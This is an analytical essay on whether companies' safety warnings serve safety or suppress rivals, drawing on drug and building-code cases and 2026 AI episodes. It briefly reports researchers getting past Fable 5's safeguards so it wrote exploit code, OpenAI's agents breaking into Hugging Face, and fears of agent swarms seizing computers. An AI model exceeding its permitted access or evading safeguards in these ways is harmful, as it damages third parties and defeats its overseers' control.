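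On 19 March 2013, four weeks before the patent expired, Purdue went further and asked the FDA to cancel its approval of the original tablet. According to the FDA's *Purdue Pharma L.P.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2013), the company wrote that no label or safety programme could make the tablet's benefits outweigh its risks. Purdue had sold it for more than 14 years. In 2007 an affiliated company had pleaded guilty to misleading doctors by telling them that OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Purdue played down the danger until it could protect its sales by insisting on it.

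The FDA ruled in Purdue's favour on the day the patent expired, announcing that it would no longer accept or approve generics based on the original tablet (FDA, 2013). It had reviewed the petitions, public comments, its own records and published research rather than simply taking Purdue's word. FDA Law Blog's *Opioid Spring Blossoms* (2013) quotes its finding that the new tablet resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving with a variety of tools and solvents. The FDA also noted that abuse of the original tablet had a long and well-documented history.

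A decision about another opioid soon afterwards suggests that the evidence mattered. Endo, the maker of Opana ER, had also replaced its painkiller with a crush-resistant version and also wanted the FDA to declare the old one unsafe. The FDA refused, partly because people could still prepare the new version for injection, and published its *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* in June 2013. People injecting the supposedly safer tablet were at the centre of an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015, and in 2017 the FDA asked Endo to take it off the market.

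Economists have since studied whether replacing the original OxyContin saved lives. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states where misuse of OxyContin had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rare. Misuse fell most where it had been most common, so the new tablet reduced misuse, as Purdue had said it would. But heroin deaths rose most in the same states. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the change, and estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented, one more person died from heroin.

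These studies measure the effect of Purdue's switch in 2010, not of the FDA's ruling in 2013. By 2013 many people had already moved to heroin, and nobody knows how many more or fewer people would have died if cheap crushable tablets had returned to pharmacies. The studies therefore do not show that the ruling was a mistake, but they show that a regulator can be right about a danger and still save few lives by removing the product if users have something worse to turn to. The same could happen with a freeze if people who want a dangerous capability can get it from a model that the freeze does not cover.

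Purdue's claim was therefore true in the sense that mattered to the FDA, and it was also worth a great deal of money to Purdue. The old tablet was easy to crush, whatever Purdue's motive for pointing it out. If an official had rejected the petition because Purdue would profit from it, generic companies could have sold a product with a known and serious fault.

### Avastin and Lucentis

Avastin and Lucentis both came from Genentech, a company in the Roche group. Junod and Canapa recount in *The Impact of Misleading Information on Competition Law* that regulators first approved Avastin, a cancer medicine, in 2004. Lucentis is a related medicine approved for eye disease, but eye doctors found that a tiny amount of Avastin also worked. A pharmacist could split one vial of Avastin into many eye injections, which in Italy cost no more than about €80 each, compared with about €900 for Lucentis.

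Roche sold Avastin, and Novartis sold Lucentis under a licence from Genentech. Roche had a financial reason to want doctors to stop using its own medicine, because it earned royalties on Lucentis, and one injection of Lucentis brought in far more money than one of Avastin.

In 2014 the Italian competition authority fined Roche and Novartis more than €90 million each. It concluded that the companies had agreed to spread concern about Avastin's safety so that doctors would prescribe Lucentis, which it considered equivalent for treating eyes. It estimated that this cost the Italian health service about €45 million extra in 2012 alone.

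The companies appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret EU competition law. The court's *The agreement between the pharmaceutical groups Roche and Novartis* (2018) summarises its answer. Two companies selling competing medicines restrict competition "by object" if they agree to give regulators, doctors and the public misleading information about the side effects of one of them. An authority can then punish the agreement without proving its effect on the market. The judges said that information is misleading if it is meant to confuse the regulators and heighten the public's sense of the risk while the science is uncertain. They left the Italian courts to decide whether Roche and Novartis had done this, and Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines in 2019.

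The safety evidence was uncertain for part of this time. In 2011 the CATT trial, funded by the American government, found that Avastin and Lucentis protected sight equally well in about 1,200 patients with a common eye disease. However, 24% of the patients on Avastin had a serious medical problem within a year, compared with 19% on Lucentis. Most of the difference came from conditions that doctors had not previously linked to this type of medicine, so it may have been due to chance. A 2014 Cochrane review by Moja and colleagues pooled nine trials and found no clear overall difference in deaths or serious side effects. Splitting vials carries a separate risk, because a careless pharmacist can contaminate the doses.

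The 2011 results could therefore have sincerely worried a safety officer at Roche. This is the hardest of the five cases to judge from the science alone, and the Italian authority relied heavily on what the companies had arranged with each other. A regulator that receives a threshold report will often likewise have one suggestive result and no second study.

### Boilers and electrical conduit

In the drug cases, a public agency or a court decided who was right. In two older American cases, private associations that write safety codes decided, and the established companies had people inside those associations.

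The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that nearly every state had made law by 1971. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler heated without water can crack or explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A small company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short delay, so that ripples on the water's surface would not keep switching the boiler off. Early in 1971, Hydrolevel won over a large Brooklyn gas company that had been buying from McDonnell & Miller.

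John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurer and was friendly with McDonnell & Miller. The two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter, which did not mention Hydrolevel. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin as chairman, so he answered a question he had helped write. He warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

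Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer the following year. When it complained, ASME confirmed that the code did not forbid time delays. But customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value. It sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though ASME had gained nothing. ASME later settled for $4.75 million, far more than the $800,000 that McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurer had together paid in earlier settlements.

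Low water in a boiler is dangerous, but whether a short delay in the cutoff added to the danger depended on where the device was mounted. Hardin's reply did not mention that a device mounted high enough would still cut off the fuel before the water fell too far.

The electrical case involved many more people. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law and insurers and builders also rely on. Conduit is the pipe that protects wiring inside walls, and in 1980 most of it was steel. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install, and proposed that the 1981 code allow it. An expert panel of the association agreed. The proposal then needed a majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote.

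Opponents argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. As the Supreme Court recounts in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the steel companies also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, at a cost of more than $100,000. Allied Tube, the largest steel-conduit maker, supplied 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold nothing electrical, and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the proposal, and it failed by 394 votes to 390.

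Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Allied Tube by seven votes to two, rejecting the company's argument that the law protected its campaign as lobbying.

The fumes were a real concern, because the plastic gives off hydrogen chloride when it burns and steel does not. The 1984 edition of the code allowed the plastic conduit in buildings of up to three floors, and later editions allowed it in taller ones with extra fire protection. The experts had found a limit that dealt with the risk, while a complete ban dealt with it but also gave the steel companies three more years without a competitor.

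### Signs an official can check

Five things recur in these cases, and an official could look for each of them in a threshold report.

| Sign | Suboxone | OxyContin | Avastin and Lucentis | Boiler device | Plastic conduit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim comes as a rival enters | Yes, months before generics | Yes, as the patent expired | Partly, since Avastin was already in use | Yes, after the rival won a big customer | Yes, before the vote to admit plastic |
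| The remedy spares the company making the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company has a substitute in hand | Film | Crush-resistant tablet | Lucentis, through royalties | Its existing device | Steel conduit |
| The company selects its evidence | Yes | Not in what the FDA relied on | Yes, according to the Italian authority | Yes | It relied on votes instead |
| The judge has a stake | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

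A report's timing relative to a rival's launch is the easiest sign to check, but for AI it is probably the weakest. Leading developers release models so often that almost any threshold report will come shortly before some rival's launch. A new competitor can also give a company an honest reason to report a danger. Generic OxyContin, for example, would have increased the danger by putting more crushable tablets into circulation. Comparing the date of the report with the date when the company first had the evidence is more revealing. Reckitt had been running a programme to protect children from its tablets since 2003, and it decided to withdraw them about a year before observers expected generics. An AI developer's test logs would allow the same comparison.

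An official can check whether a remedy spares the company that reported the danger by asking what that company has already done about it. Purdue stopped selling the old tablet more than two years before the FDA ruled, while Reckitt kept selling a product it had publicly called unsafe. A developer that reports a dangerous model and keeps selling access to it is acting more like Reckitt, unless it can show that its safeguards work and its rivals' do not. The official should also look for a smaller remedy the company has passed over, such as blister packs for Suboxone or a height limit on plastic conduit. If a developer asks for a halt to all training when a filter on biology questions would deal with the danger it describes, it should have to explain why the filter is not enough.

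Even a company that gives up its own product may lose little. Reckitt and Purdue each condemned a medicine that had made them rich, but each had a patented replacement to sell. A developer that has just finished training a safer successor is in much the same position as Purdue in 2010. Alder, in the worked example, could likewise fall back on an older model if it was good enough. An official should therefore ask whether the reporter has a good enough older model, or an unreleased one that the rule would not cover.

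Selective evidence is harder to detect because the company holds the files. It helps to ask exactly what the company compared. Reckitt's study compared two kinds of packaging, but the company drew a conclusion about two kinds of medicine. An AI developer could mislead in the same way, deliberately or not, by testing its own model with tools and expert help and comparing the result with a rival's score on plain questions. The official should also ask for the tests the company left out. Indivior's 2020 settlement with the FTC requires the company to tell the FTC whenever it files a petition about a medicine with the FDA, and to send both agencies all the relevant studies and data, including any that hurt its case. Its 2023 settlement with the states requires it to inform them of its petitions too, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general.

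A company may also have no good evidence for or against its safety claims. Reckitt argued in court that nobody had proved its claims wrong. The judge allowed the buyers' case to continue, replying that accepting that argument would reward a company for not doing the studies. As Tushnet describes the ruling, a jury could find that Reckitt had misled doctors by pretending to have scientific support it lacked. A developer that is only guessing about its rivals' models should likewise say so.

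A judge with a stake in the outcome does the most damage, because the company then no longer needs good evidence. Hardin's reply and the steel companies' votes carried the authority of respected safety organisations, and customers could not see who was behind them. An official can ask who wrote the question, who wrote the answer and who pays each of them. These questions matter for AI because the people best able to judge a model's capabilities often work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to sell it their services. The boiler case also shows that a judge can have a dangerous conflict of interest without being an employee of the company, since Hardin worked for an insurer.

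The same problem arises less obviously when a rule lets a company obstruct its rivals' return to the market. In 2011 the FDA said it would not approve generic Suboxone tablets until their makers agreed on a joint safety programme with Reckitt. The generic companies complained that Reckitt would not say what it wanted in the programme, and Reckitt denied stalling. Similarly, if trailing AI companies need the leader's test materials or technical advice before a regulator will lift a freeze, the leader can prolong the freeze by responding slowly.

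### How much the signs can prove

The danger from OxyContin was real, yet the case shows three of the five signs. The timing was convenient, the remedy spared Purdue, and the company had a substitute ready. These signs show that a company stands to gain from a safety claim, but they are little help in judging whether the claim is wrong. The other two, selected evidence and a judge with a stake, bear more directly on whether to believe the claim, and neither was behind the FDA's decision on OxyContin.

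Convenient timing can be much weaker evidence that a report is overstated than hidden contrary results are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 threshold reports are overstated, and that convenient timing appears in 90% of the overstated reports and 60% of the sound ones, because rivals are always about to launch something. An official would then see it in 18 overstated reports and 48 sound ones, so a conveniently timed report would have an 18 in 66, or 27%, chance of being overstated, barely higher than the 20% for all reports. If hidden contrary results turned up in half of the overstated reports but only 5% of the sound ones, they would appear in 10 overstated reports and 4 sound ones, and a report with such results would have a 71% chance of being overstated.

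Nobody can work out the true percentages from these cases, because four of the five are known mainly through lawsuits or fines. People sue when they think a company has wronged them, and rarely when a company raises a safety concern that turns out to be right. A collection of lawsuits therefore makes safety campaigns look more dishonest than they usually are. It also doesn't show how often honest companies raise concerns at a convenient time or have a substitute ready, which an official needs to know before treating either as suspicious.

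Some successful abuses also never lead to lawsuits. Hydrolevel might never have learned why it was losing sales if a customer had not told it about the letter. Some small companies must have failed without finding out why, or without the money to sue. The signs also look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time, because cases that reach court come with internal emails and sworn testimony, which an official judging a threshold report in its first week will not have.

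The FDA's files would make a fairer sample. Before approving a generic version of a medicine that its maker has stopped selling, the agency must decide whether the maker withdrew it because of problems with safety or effectiveness, even if no one sues. In spring 2013 it accepted the safety argument for OxyContin and rejected it for Opana ER and Suboxone. Three decisions are too few to estimate a rate, but someone could go through the rest, note which makers had a patented replacement ready, and count how often the FDA agreed that the old product was unsafe.

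## What AI developers' warnings have led to so far

AI developers were warning about their own models before any law required it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English, and held back the full version because people might use it for spam, impersonation or fake news. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody else had to stop work in the meantime, and two recent graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August.

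In June 2026 Anthropic had to take its best models off the market because the US government thought them dangerous. The company's own warnings had helped to alarm officials.

### The Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave selected companies access and later added more, but did not make the model generally available. This was a threshold report, but it did not automatically trigger restrictions on anyone.

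Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the warning to Washington the same month. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Amodei had in effect announced a cyber weapon and "got everyone really worried". But Sacks acknowledged that there was "some truth" in it, according to O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

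The Mythos warning has little in common with Reckitt's campaign against its own tablets. Reckitt went on selling a product it had called unsafe, while Anthropic kept its most capable model off general sale for nine weeks, until it had a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Anthropic could still sell older Claude models in the meantime. Calling a product too powerful to release also advertises it, and Anthropic may well have won customers that way, but it could have done so without any restriction on its rivals.

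On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that developers may share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. Taking part is voluntary. Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or advance approval for AI models. Officials were still working out the vetting process when they first needed it.

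### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

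Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Strictly speaking, this was a finding about safeguards rather than a new capability, and it came from a company that had not built the model. Anyone drafting a trigger for a freeze would have to decide whether such a finding counts.

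*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding reached the government. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared for the financial system. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, so it may be biased in the company's favour.

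On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had not previously suggested that it considered Fable a national security threat. Amodei had complained in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

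The directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept selling its other models.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports.

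### Was the danger real?

The government said little publicly about its reasons. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which cited national security (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". After the order was lifted, he posted that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Enterprise AI World). He also said that they had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

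"Approve" was an odd word to use four weeks after an order disclaimed any power to license models. The disclaimer did not protect Anthropic because the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. A legislature that sets careful conditions for a new trigger should check which older powers would let officials avoid those conditions.

Anthropic disputed the danger from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor, already known, and discoverable with other companies' public models. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since every developer's safeguards have some weakness. If any narrow way past a safeguard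 is enough to trigger a freeze, a company that wants to freeze a rival only has to look for a weakness in the rival's model, and it will probably find one.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested the claim that Fable had made something new possible. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is the most useful evidence in the affair because it shows how much the finding added to what people could already do. It came from the company that most wanted Fable back on the market, but others can check it by running the same tests on public models.

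Anthropic's view has some outside support from Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former head of security at Facebook. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the directive had a factual basis. He had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. If the administration wanted to beat China, he said, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Stamos is also an executive at Corridor, an AI security company, and he reviewed an analysis rather than testing Fable himself. His view still counts for more than Anthropic's because he had no comparable stake in the model.

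Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. According to Anthropic's summary of their views, the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, officials froze a model whose safeguards their own specialists rated highly, and seem to have learned of that rating afterwards.

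There is a case for acting first, because officials could not be sure on Friday afternoon that the weakness was narrow. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a complete way past its safeguards might have put Mythos-level hacking skills in criminals' hands within hours. The episode also did some good, since Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work.

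That case would be stronger if the government had compared Fable with other models over the weekend. Anthropic had tried at least one rival model by Friday night, so a narrow check would have taken much less than 19 days. The weakness now appears to have been real but minor, and the government treated it as major. Nobody has shown that Amazon exaggerated its researchers' findings. If anyone did overstate them, it may have happened somewhere between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the Commerce Department's letter.

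### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI received similar but milder treatment. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier.

OpenAI had not filed a threshold report. It said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that unforeseen risks were possible, especially if people combined the model with other tools. OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step and expected wider release within weeks. It also said that this kind of government decision about access should not become the default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the administration was choosing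 who could use each new model company by company, without any law or process.

The limits on Sol were the closest 2026 came to the worked example, where a leader's warning slows its competitor. Officials had been growing more anxious since Anthropic described Mythos, and that anxiety probably contributed to the limits. But Anthropic could hardly have planned this to get ahead, since Fable was off the market when the limits began.

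| | Mythos warning | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawal | GPT-5.6 Sol limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern | Anthropic | Amazon | The administration |
| Who checked first | Anthropic | Amazon's researchers; Anthropic and CAISI tested during the freeze | OpenAI, which put Sol below its own threshold |
| What stopped | General sale of Mythos, by Anthropic's choice | All access to both models | Access for all but about 20 customers |
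| For how long | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | Fable 5: 19 days. Mythos 5: 14 days for the first users to return, longer for others | From 26 June; OpenAI expected weeks |
| Who could have gained | Anthropic, through publicity | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Chinese developers | Developers with unrestricted models |

### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had more connections to Fable 5 than any other outside company. It is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and its main cloud provider. It also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, AWS, and develops competing models.

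Amazon had financial reasons not to hurt Anthropic, though an official who knew only about the companies' competing models might have suspected Amazon of trying to. Amazon owned part of Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion and which had filed paperwork to list its shares, so a ban on Anthropic's best product was bad news for Amazon too. Amazon also lost whatever it would have earned by selling Fable through AWS. Jassy's remark looks unlike part of a planned campaign, since it was an offhand comment on a call about another subject, assuming that Nolan's sources described it accurately.

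Anthropic's rivals had more to gain. Suppose that, in the worked example, Alder loses its best model for 19 days and falls back on an older one, cutting its income from 4 a month to 2. Alder loses about 1.3, or $130 million, and gets nothing in return because Birch keeps training. The real figures are unknown, and some of Anthropic's customers probably used Opus 4.8 and waited. But a freeze that affects only the leader always reduces the leader's income while its followers keep training, so a follower could profit from reporting a weakness in the leader's model. There is no sign that any follower did so in June.

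Since then, Amazon has also been helping Anthropic, along with Microsoft, Google and other partners, to draft a common scale for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It has four criteria: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first. Such a scale might well have prevented the June freeze. But the companies writing it own, sell or compete with the models that officials would use it to judge, and Anthropic proposed it just after a freeze that it considered unjustified.

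### Amodei's September essay

While Anthropic was fighting the June directive, it was also asking for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Its 4 June call was the first explicit one by a leading developer, according to Axios. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

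Support grew after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international arrangement that could slow AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

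In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that started the main argument. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

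Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to that of its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them.

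A slowdown can help a leader as much as a complete stop can. Suppose Alder and Birch both work at half speed for a year. Birch now needs 12 months to do 6 months' work, so Alder stays ahead all year and earns 48. Alder loses 5 because its own progress slows, as it did in the six-month freeze, and ends up with the same 43. But if the rule slowed only the most capable developer, Birch would catch up on schedule and Alder would end up with 31, 5 less than with no rule. Amodei's essay is compatible with either arrangement.

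He also wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. Someone suspicious of Anthropic could read this as an admission that the plan would protect the company's position. A more charitable reading is that no company would fall behind by being careful, which is the main problem coordination is supposed to solve. Under either reading, the leading company would keep its lead.

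### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had accused Anthropic of something similar before the essay. In July, he said the company "doesn't want to have the competition" from models that anyone can download and modify, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to efforts to label Chinese models of this kind as stolen technology, which he thought would deter American companies from building on them.

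Sacks answered the September essay more bluntly. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended to "form a cartel", and he denied that METR was independent of Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his view that the companies should instead slow down voluntarily, ask for nothing in return, and face product-liability claims if their models do harm. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser, so he too may have commercial interests in how the government regulates AI.

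Sacks's suggestion is a useful test of sincerity, but it would be unfair as the only test. A leader that slows down alone loses its advantage to rivals that ignore the danger. A company that sincerely believes in the danger could therefore refuse to slow down alone, for the same reason its employees gave in their petition. The test can still show how much a company will give up before anyone else does.

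The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, describes how the proposed rules might help Anthropic. Large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits, but start-ups cannot. An approval process based on model size would be easier for Anthropic than for smaller companies, and would hold back Meta's downloadable models, which the column puts about four months behind the best. Amodei's essay did not mention liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its models did more. Erickson admits that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so its figures need checking. Its reasoning about fixed costs is sound, although the manufacturing data suggest that size alone does not make a rule profitable for a company.

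Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considers the current winner of the AI race. He expects the company to revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf objects to letting companies design their own rules at all, so his argument does not depend on proving bad faith. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

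Others focus on money. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, noted that both companies were warning of danger just when they needed investors for their stock-market listings. A reputation for caution might help attract those investors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of future catastrophe also draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that a race costing billions may be a poor sales pitch, in which case a slower one might suit every large developer.

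AI companies made these suspicions worse by asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

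By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies planning a secret cartel do not usually announce it, so this openness is some evidence of honesty. It matters less to customers, who could wait longer for better models whether any agreement was public or secret.

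### How far the replies go

Anthropic's first reply is that it has supported regulation for years. It published a safety policy in September 2023, and after the Paris AI summit in February 2025 it said that governments should enforce transparency about such policies. This earlier record is better evidence of sincerity than anything it said in 2026, because few people would have called Anthropic the leader in 2023, and a company that is behind has little reason to support rules that hurt followers.

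In 2023 Anthropic supported tests and disclosure, but by late 2026 Amodei wanted limits on the speed of progress. He explains the change by arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. That is plausible, and the Hugging Face break-in gave him a new reason to worry. But a pause would have left Anthropic behind in 2023 and would leave it in front now, so the timing fits self-interest equally well.

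OpenAI points to training it has paused. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause training its models, and in September a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said it had recently paused training its most advanced ones. A pause that binds only OpenAI costs it money without freezing competitors, so it is stronger evidence than an essay. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the pause lasted and what it delayed, because a company that has just had a serious security failure might need to stop for a while anyway.

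The companies can also cite competitors' support as evidence that the plan would not mainly protect Anthropic. Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators within a day of Amodei's essay, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably too. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Salop and Scheffman explained, a restriction can raise profits for everyone already in the market. OpenAI might gain from slower spending, or from rules that kept smaller companies out, even if Anthropic gained more. An official would learn most from the opinions of companies missing from this agreement, such as start-ups and developers of downloadable models.

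The employees' petition is harder to dismiss as a commercial scheme. Its 1,200 signatories included people at four competing companies, and some of them described a danger to human survival. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, so they too could profit from a slowdown that protected those companies. But it would be hard to recruit so many people into such a scheme, and some of them presumably expected to lose from a slowdown.

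In November, after Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The record supports part of this claim. Anthropic held back Mythos, set Fable's safeguards so strictly that users complained, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Each measure put Anthropic at some disadvantage without restricting other developers. For evidence beyond Amodei's word, an official could ask for the sales forecasts from before each decision.

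He also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after his company had asked for a way to do it. Karpf might see that as one of the convenient revisions he predicted, though the two positions don't quite contradict each other, since someone can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it yet. Officials should read the exact proposal each time rather than rely on a company's reputation for favouring or opposing a pause.

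### What anyone can say about motive

Amodei admits that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example works better if the company is ahead, because it can then influence others more strongly. Someone who believes this has a safety reason to protect the company's lead as well as a commercial one. Both motives lead to the same action, so it is hard to tell them apart, and even a complete set of internal emails might not show which came first.

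The five signs from the earlier cases give a similar result. In September Anthropic was ahead, was preparing to sell shares, and had current models to sell during any slowdown, so it clearly stood to gain. The sign that would count most against it is hidden contrary evidence, and none has turned up. The remaining sign is a judge with a stake in the outcome. Critics say METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it, but METR has not ordered anyone to freeze.

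Apparently, no AI developer has been shown to have overstated a danger in order to freeze its rivals. The accusations made in 2026 are mainly about who would benefit. Sacks accepted that Mythos was dangerous to some extent, Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, and the consumers' lawsuit alleges an agreement to slow down rather than a false test result. The one freeze that removed leading models from the market hit the company that had warned most loudly, after another company reported a weakness.

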